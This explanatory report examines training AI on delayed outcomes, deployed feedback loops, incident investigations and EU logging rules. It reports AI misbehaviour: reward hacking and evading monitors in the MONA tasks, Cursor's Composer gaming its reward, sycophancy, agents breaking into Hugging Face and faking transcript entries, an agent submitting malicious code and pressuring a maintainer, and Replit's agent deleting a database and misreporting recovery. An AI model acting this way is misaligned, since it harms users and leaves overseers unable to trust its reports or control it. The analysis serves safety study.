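A model trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. Training does not reward it for setting up a trick in one step that would earn more reward in the next.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on the program passing those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

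In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The model could improve its score by using a fact it wasn't supposed to use, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned that fact. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the fact through the tone of the summary, which the monitor rarely detected. The model trained with MONA decided about as well as was possible without the fact.

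In the third task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. MONA prevented this, but the behavior returned as the researchers let the agent take more of its future rewards into account.

MONA's drawback is that the model can't learn a good strategy that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably never have found it. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak, and used where too little was at stake, to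 need it. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

One experiment in the MONA paper is directly relevant to late results. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with an apparently better one by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and using the outcome as the reward for the summary. The hidden signals came back, because the model learned to write summaries that steered the copy. The paper concludes that the overseer should judge whether a plan seems good without seeing what it leads to. It ranks an overseer's predictions as the safest source of reward, followed by simulated outcomes and then real outcomes, at which point MONA becomes ordinary training again. Editing the January reward in September would fall at the least safe end of this scale.

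They address their disagreement with Liang and colleagues by describing hindsight as a remedy for flattery, which takes only one step, but they worry that it encourages tricks that take several. I think the two sets of results are compatible because the experiments scored different outcomes. In the shop, a chatbot could improve the measured outcome by steering customers towards a television that works, whereas the measured outcome in the loan task rewarded something forbidden. Late results are therefore most useful when the company would be happy for the model to improve them by any available method. A contract's financial result probably doesn't meet that condition, because an agent could reduce recorded losses by choosing only the safest and most expensive suppliers, or by making deliveries harder to classify as late.

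Readers of a post about the paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also objected that a model rewarded for steps that look good may learn to please the judge without getting anything done. The reply was that an overseer who sees the run so far can correct most mistakes at the next step. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, they can then approve going back and clicking on "Book". The agent would be inefficient but still useful. This reply is convincing for web pages, where mistakes show up immediately, but less so for clause 14, where the overseer learns nothing from the next step.

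Someone also asked whether MONA is simply feedback on the process instead of the result. The reply was that MONA also stops rewards from passing back to earlier steps, and that this was the only difference between the two kinds of training in the main experiments.

The overseer in the grid task had perfect foresight, which no company has. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The agent never cheated, but it did the job properly in only 11.9 per cent of attempts. In the original experiment's published data, the agent did the job properly in 99.9 per cent of attempts under the perfect overseer and cheated in 91.5 per cent under ordinary training. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably not learned the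 task yet. An agent that can't do the task can't cheat at it either, so this result leaves open whether a learned overseer would be safe once the agent became competent.

### When nobody observed the alternative

Resolved forecasts, simulators and a company's own log differ in what they reveal about the choice that nobody made.

| Source | What the trainer knows about another choice |
|---|---|
| Resolved forecast | Its exact score, because the forecast didn't affect the event |
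| Simulator | What the simulator's rules produce |
| The company's log | Nothing directly, though similar cases may have gone the other way |

The pump company could use the forecasting method now, because it has years of contracts and delivery dates. It could train a model to predict late deliveries from what the company knew when it signed each contract. The lawyer could use the predictions to see where a limit on liability matters most, but not to find out whether a foundry would accept 10 per cent or what price it would ask in return. Once the company acts on the forecasts, they also affect what happens. If it drops every foundry that the model predicts will deliver late, it will never find out which of them would have delivered on time.

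A simulator can be used to answer the question about 10 per cent, but the answer depends on the rules its designers wrote. In SMB Bench, shoppers' demand follows a pattern from public sales data, but the designers specified how restaurants react to short deliveries. A model trained in the simulator learns that reaction whether or not real restaurants behave that way. Bansal and colleagues also kept only tasks in which the delayed effect was large and a remedy existed, so the failure rates don't measure how often such problems arise in ordinary business.

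The company could check a contract simulator by feeding it the choices in the log and comparing its results with the recorded outcomes. That would show whether the simulator gets familiar contracts wrong. It wouldn't test the simulator on terms the company has never used, such as a 5 per cent limit, and a simulator would be most useful for those. The company would still have to try the most promising terms in a random share of real drafts and wait for the deliveries.

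## Deployed systems that learn from their own logs

Companies have trained software on the results of its own live decisions for at least a decade, mostly where those results arrive within minutes or hours. Examples include a click on a headline and a programmer's reaction to an edit.

### Microsoft's Decision Service

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, described the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learns which option to choose in each situation. The MSN homepage used it to pick the most prominent news story:

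1. The software gives the decision a unique key and looks at the reader's location, any known browsing history and the available stories.
2. It picks a story and logs the situation, the choice and the propensity under that key.
3. If the reader clicks, the browser reports the click with the same key.
4. After ten minutes, the software joins the click to the decision. If no click has arrived, it records a zero.
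5. The learner updates its policy, the rule for choosing stories, and MSN receives a new version every five minutes.

The software picked a story at random a third of the time. With 30 stories available, each had at least a 1.1 per cent chance of being picked, so engineers could use the log to see how any of them performed. The ten-minute wait applied even to stories that readers clicked immediately, because otherwise they would have looked better than stories with slower clicks. The software also computed its random numbers from the key and logged the policy's version, so engineers could repeat any decision exactly.

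In a two-week test against the editors' ordering, clicks rose by more than 25 per cent in one part of the page and by 5.3 per cent in another with ten times the traffic. The media site Complex gained over 30 per cent, and an advertising firm's revenue rose by 18 per cent compared with a method that ignored context. For unresponsive cloud servers, wasted time would fall by an estimated 19 per cent, based on stored data. That log was unusually informative because the old rule always waited ten minutes before acting, so the result of any shorter wait could be worked out from it.

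Agarwal and colleagues took several logging errors they had met in practice and reproduced them in MSN's data. They then compared each policy's estimated performance in training with its performance on later data. With correct logs, the two were within 5 per cent of each other.

| Error | How they reproduced it | Gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Some rewards arrive early | Moved clicks on two popular stories ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
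| Wrong propensity | Overrode 10% of choices but kept the old probabilities | 3.0 times |
| The choice leaks into the context | Added a field marking the chosen story | 8.7 times |
| Context changes after the decision | Replaced the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
| Context goes missing | Removed readers' demographic data | 2.4 times |

The second error happened when MSN's editors replaced the story the software had chosen and the log recorded their choice as the software's. The pump company would make the same mistake if its manager changed the agent's 10 per cent limit to 1 per cent and the log stored only the signed contract. The record would then combine the agent's propensity for the 10 per cent limit with the result of the 1 per cent limit.

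### Products that retrain on users' reactions

Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in 2025 how the company trains it on these reactions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

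0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's model does best when it makes a suggestion only if the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 per cent. After each update, Cursor releases the new model to users and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Because the model being trained also made the suggestions, Cursor doesn't have to reweight old data with propensities.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was almost entirely that they were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

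Composer is Cursor's agent for longer coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, and that Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

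Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor turned its logs into rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

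GitHub has had similar trouble choosing what to measure for its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that aiming only for a high acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company also counts the accepted characters that programmers keep. Its new model raised that number by 20 per cent, but an early version of it wrote too many comments because training favoured longer suggestions.

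In customer service, the signal is whether the agent solved the problem, which is closer to the result a business wants. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Intercom trained its agent's model, Fin Apex, with rewards based on real resolutions. Intercom says the first version raised one gaming company's resolution rate from 68 to 75 per cent. According to Fin, version 2.0 achieved 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions than the first. These are the seller's own comparisons, and a customer can confirm a resolution that later fails, for example when a promised refund doesn't arrive.

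Cursor has also used its logs to train a general model. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, from July 2026, announced a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' work with agents. The announcement doesn't mention any reward computed from how that work turned out.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

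OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, the company doesn't attribute the problem to the ratings alone.

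Users' quick approval also led OpenAI to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In a small live test, users seemed to like the new model, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

An experiment at Meta measured the effect of giving users' quick approval more weight. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from the user, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

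| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too early. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn. The 28 per cent gain amounted to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers.

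### Whether later outcomes would have helped

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That suggests later feedback would have corrected the model, though this probably depends on which later outcome the company measured.

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings became much less satisfied once they learned what they had bought. Someone who left a job because ChatGPT encouraged an impulsive decision might also rate the advice lower six months later. OpenAI would have to ask that person to find out, because the consequences wouldn't appear in the chat log.

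Companies can more easily measure whether users come back, but training a model on return visits might reward flattery, as training on quick approval does. In Han and colleagues' data, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of answers with a heart on a user's first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the user was active 8 to 14 days later. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5 per cent higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. Han and colleagues controlled for some differences, such as the number of prompts on the first day, but didn't test whether warmer answers bring people back.

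Even a good measure of later outcomes would not have caught this update in time, because it was fully live for only about three days before the rollback began. OpenAI could have used later outcomes only from conversations with earlier models, for example to learn which kinds of answers people come to regret. Human judgement worked faster, since the testers had doubts before the release and staff saw the problem within two days after it. OpenAI's remedies also focused on the period before release, and included tests for sycophancy and a commitment to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good.

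### Users and failures missing from the log

About one in 1,000 Meta AI messages gets a heart. Han and colleagues labeled all messages without a heart as zero in their training data, whether the user disliked the answer or just didn't react. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who wanted facts had less influence on the reward. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

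A product's approval rating can rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot that flatters them. Fifty like the flattery and give a thumbs-up, and the other 50 want frank advice and give a thumbs-down. If 30 of the second group leave, approval rises from 50 to 71 per cent (50 out of 70) without anyone changing their mind. A company that trains the next version on those ratings will give even less weight to frank advice. A randomised test can avoid this false improvement by counting everyone assigned to each version, including those who left, but it won't show why they left.

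When people keep using a system without reporting problems, it can be unclear whether its output was good. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, say that Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, but the user may have missed a bug. Cursor also measures a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed periods. This could reveal problems that users didn't mention at the time, though code in an abandoned project would also remain unchanged.

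Code that is accepted quickly may not be kept for long. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026), which summarises a study of 110,000 pull requests, reports that about half of human-written additions were unchanged after three days, compared with well under half of those by agents. However, 75.3 per cent of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were for projects with no stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), compared with 40.5 per cent of those by people. Programmers probably rewrite code more often in such early-stage projects, whoever wrote it, so the comparison needs care.

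Some cases are missing because the company excludes them from training. Fin doesn't train on conversations from customers who have opted out, use its European or Australian hosting, or have the agreement that American law requires for handling patient data. Its model therefore probably learns little from medical cases.

Removing failed runs from the training data can be worse, because the model may learn to produce the kind of run that gets removed. *Learning on the job*, a talk by Feng (2026), describes a training run in a simulated environment that dropped any attempt exceeding its time limit. On a hard problem, the model could avoid a score of zero by making many slow tool calls until time ran out. This is the same flaw as Composer's broken tool calls. A pump company that excluded cancelled contracts from its training data might likewise teach its agent to write contracts that foundries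 cancel.

### From minutes to months

| System | Signal | Wait for the signal | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Seconds | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| MSN homepage | Click | Up to 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Composer | Reaction to an edit | Within an hour | As little as 5 hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Usually during the chat | About two months for major updates |
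| Pump company's contract | Avoidable loss | Eight months | – |

Agarwal and colleagues report that the delay between a decision and its outcome is usually seconds to days in applications like theirs. In law, a clause may not matter until there is a dispute. In medicine, a treatment's effect on survival can take years to appear, and a company may also need years to learn whether a new factory was a good idea.

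A model retrained every five hours would go through more than 1,100 versions between the January draft and the September loss, so the loss would be evidence about a model the company had long since replaced. The conditions the model learned from may also change. On MSN, a policy trained on one day's clicks did 73 per cent as well the next day as a policy trained on the next day's data, and 46 per cent as well the day after. Foundries change more slowly than the news, but a price shock could still make last year's contracts a poor guide.

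None of these companies describes training a language model on outcomes that arrived months after its output, though others may do so without publishing it. Han and colleagues name retention and trust as future goals, but warn that very long-term signals can be hard to predict from individual answers. Jackson and colleagues are adapting Composer's training to tasks on which users may give feedback only every few hours or less often. They expect this feedback to be clearer because the user will judge a finished piece of work.

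Much current research still concerns early signals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from the user's next message by comparing the model's original answer with what it would have written had it seen that message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes learning from text such as error messages, and notes that the provider's servers usually can't reach the environment where the model is working. Feng describes a model that keeps learning from all its deployed work, but as a goal rather than a demonstrated result.

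The pump company could copy the Decision Service's keys, logged propensities and fixed wait, extending the wait from ten minutes to a year, but it would have little data to learn from. MSN's learner overtook the editors after 65,000 decisions, or about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. At 500 contracts a year, the company would need 130 years to make that many decisions. Choosing between two templates should take far fewer decisions than choosing among dozens of news stories, but each decision would still take a year to score.

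## Incident reports: what investigators could and could not reconstruct

Investigators of an incident depend on the records of that one event, so losing a few can do more harm than it would to a company training a model on thousands of records. People have usually kept the records of an incident for some other purpose. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, what investigators could reconstruct depended heavily on who held which records and whether anyone could still run the model.

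### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The company used AI models to analyse the log, and within hours it had a timeline, a list of the credentials the attackers had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoys. The successful path lay among thousands of failed attempts, and a later company post, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, called reconstructing it by hand "impractical".

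Investigators couldn't tell from the log whose agents they were. Hugging Face suggested they ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open model. In fact, most of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI had started the agents as part of a security test called ExploitGym.

OpenAI held the other half of the record without realising it. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led its staff to the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These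 details served as shared identifiers, although nobody had planned them for that purpose.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside a service that supplies software packages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents using such a board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They replaced the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. More logging would probably not have helped, because people had seen the evidence and underestimated it.

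### Checking whether the record was complete

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

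The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their copy of the board had 1.2 million entries because the agents had split their files into small pieces.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but the set was far from complete. To test its coverage, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three of these. OpenAI ran a larger check and put the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

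OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six only to an agent, and could not trace the last one. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

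This check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The larger set also changed the findings. The researchers learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

### Reading millions of words

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, then wrote reports and picked out examples. The researchers checked what they could, but the reports came to well over a thousand pages.

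The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had described malicious code as innocent, and the analysis didn't make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, where it made up about 5 per cent of the agents, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it was misleading them. But they say the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. Models often identify the wrong step even in short logs, so their findings about single events deserve more caution than the broad picture.

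The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened. The researchers estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested their method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Most of the test cases came from stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, but said that reconstructing all of them would have taken too much time and computing power.

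### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motives from their actions. Fortune (2026) quotes an employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent was finding out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test.

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' full reasoning traces. They had an analysis agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

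| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
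| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60 per cent of them and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The researchers therefore concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had the same transcripts but describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

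Most agents gave both reasons, so the disagreement is about which mattered more. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The traces are strong evidence that the agents had both motives, but weak evidence about which was stronger. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that wants to know how its work will be graded.

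The agents seem to have been candid in their traces. They wrote openly about cheating, and a search for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none. Some agents seemed to assume that the scorer would see their actions but not their reasoning.

### Altered entries and missing ones

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that an agent had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI wasn't using one. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but note that they might have missed more careful fakes.

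OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, but neither explains why their findings differ. A separate record of which commands actually ran, like the ledger Dai and colleagues tested, could resolve the discrepancy.

Some of the record was missing. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of their activity after they found the board. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know which one or why. Their copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had regained administrator access to the service that held it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly,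 but can't rule it out.

The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that replacing the package service had erased the earlier board. But OpenAI also says that it preserved the old system's storage, and it quotes a message from 12 May, so at least part of that record survived. The gap may therefore have come as much from the investigators' access and agreed scope as from lost data.

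The most important thing missing was the model itself. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't replay a run with one thing changed, for example to test whether the same agents would have attacked if their tasks had been solvable.

Judging by the logs, impossible tasks appear to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. But agents with hard tasks may also have worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, and investigators can't separate the two effects using these figures. OpenAI later ran a related experiment with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test fell to less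 than a hundredth of its former level.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the model had learned to behave this way, because training was outside their agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI reviewed its own training records and reported, without outside confirmation, that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, and that such behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the model.

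### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In its July 2026 incident, one organisation both designed the test and held the records of every run.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents had to solve a security challenge with internet access and with some of the developers' safeguards turned off. On 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed each one with automated scans and by hand. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code.

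When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edited version could have misled an investigator who saw nothing else, but AISI had its own record of the run.

Because AISI reviewed all 122 runs, it could also tell how common the behaviour was. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and one run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Comparing the runs also showed that faulty instructions can't be the whole cause. In some runs, they had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions.

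It was unclear from the logs whether the agent thought its targets were real. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed and said it was still analyzing it. In October, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

Investigators can test an explanation that the logs leave open by rerunning the scenario with one statement changed. For example, the model may have attacked partly because it believed the project's maintainer was fictional. To test this, investigators could change the instructions to say that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the test. If the model then attacked less often, that belief probably contributed to the original attack, but if it attacked just as often, the belief would be a poor explanation.

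Such a test is limited because the model may not believe the statement about the real person, and because the results would describe what Mythos 5 tends to do rather than what one agent believed in July.

### A deleted database

Commercial incidents often come with much less evidence. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, although he had told it to make no changes. In the parts of the conversation that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that nobody could restore the data. The second statement was wrong, because Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature.

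Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, apologised, and promised a review of what had happened. He also announced that Replit would separate customers' development databases from their live ones. The conversation and Masad's statement establish what the agent did, but not why. The model wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", but the same conversation shows that its account was unreliable. An investigator would need the full trajectory to find the cause.

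Lemkin's most useful record was the backup, though it wouldn't have explained the incident. The pump company has no equivalent because no backup can replace the contract it signed with the one it should have signed.

### Which incidents become public

A case report can show that a particular piece of evidence was decisive. For example, without the matching credentials, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have kept investigating the same attack separately for some time. But a company that can't work out what happened has little to publish, so case reports can't tell us how often companies' logs are good enough.

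Suppose 100 companies have serious incidents with AI agents, and only 20 have logs good enough to explain them. Ten of those 20 publish a report, and so do two of the other 80. Ten of the 12 published reports (83 per cent) then describe adequate logs, although only 20 per cent of the companies had them.

Incident reports also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. AISI's incident came to light through unusual network traffic, and the institute is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. OpenAI found much of the earlier misbehaviour only by going back through millions of old runs.

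Investigators also rarely have full control over what they examine and report. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report mentions. They also admit that, in some drafting decisions, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

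To estimate how often logs are enough to explain an incident, someone would have to choose the incidents before knowing whether they can be explained. The EU's duty to investigate serious incidents could produce such a sample, but only if failed investigations are made public too. A single company could start with its own files. The pump company, for example, could list its last 50 contract disputes, try to trace each disputed clause to a run and a step, and count how often it succeeded.

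## Laws, standards and company policies: what is kept and for how long

A company can trace the source of an old dispute only if the logs still exist. Some laws require companies to keep such records for a minimum period, while AI providers often promise to delete them by a certain date. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws, and its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces). Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

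Drafting a purchasing contract is on neither list, so the Act doesn't require anyone to log the January run. It would require logging if the pump company used AI to rank job applicants.

### What a log must contain

*Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The provider decides how much detail to record for these purposes.

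The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list omits the model version and inputs that produced no match. If the system failed to recognise a wanted person, an investigator might therefore have no image with which to retest the system.

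The Act sets no minimum log contents for an applicant-ranking system. Mahale argues that a provider could log enough for all the Act's purposes and still be unable to say which retrieval or tool call decided a particular case. For example, monthly error rates would help the provider monitor the system but wouldn't explain why it ranked a particular applicant last. The Act also requires technical documentation of how the software components fit together, but this covers the system's design and not what happened in a single run. These duties therefore reach only L0, the lowest of Mahale's four levels. He found that the words "agent" and "orchestration" don't appear in the Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping.

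*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions falls short of Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such a log doesn't show. If a recruiter accepted the AI's ranking without opening any applications, the logged tool calls would look the same as if she had read them all. But Article 12 doesn't specify whether the recruiter's conduct is an event the system must log, so the paper's argument is one reading of the law.

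AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a legally non-binding guide to record-keeping that came out of a trial with companies. It lists the fields that AI records most often contain, including a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, and the context and purpose of the record.

### The draft logging standard

Harmonised standards may eventually settle what a log should contain. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

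The Commission's request gives the standards bodies little guidance on logging. Mahale found that it asks them to cover all the elements of Article 12 but does not itself specify what logs should contain. Article 12 also leaves the detail open.

The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. Mahale, writing in September, found no harmonised standard for the Act in the Official Journal. Drafts at this stage aren't public, so prEN 18229-1 may contain a much more detailed list than the law. AESIA also names a draft international standard specifically on AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970.

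### Six months, and who has to keep the log

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Mahale points out that providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, which is 20 times the minimum for logs.

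If the six-month rule applied to the contract agent, whoever keeps its logs could delete the log of 14 January in mid-July, about two months before the castings arrived late. But six months is only the minimum, and both articles also require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. If a system's mistakes usually take eight months to appear, a provider that deletes its logs after six would struggle to argue that the period was appropriate. Neither article includes a method for choosing a longer period, and a provider may not know how long mistakes take to appear until it has kept records long enough to see them.

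Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", and the record is divided among several parties. If a vendor runs the applicant-ranking system on its own servers and the pump company sees only the rankings, the vendor has to keep most of the log. If the system checks applicants' qualifications with an outside database, the database's operator is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI system, in which case these articles don't require it to keep its records of the exchange.

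*Article 21* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets a competent authority get access to the log by making a reasoned request to the provider, though the authority receives only what the provider chose to record. The article gives no such right to a rejected applicant or a company that suffered a loss.

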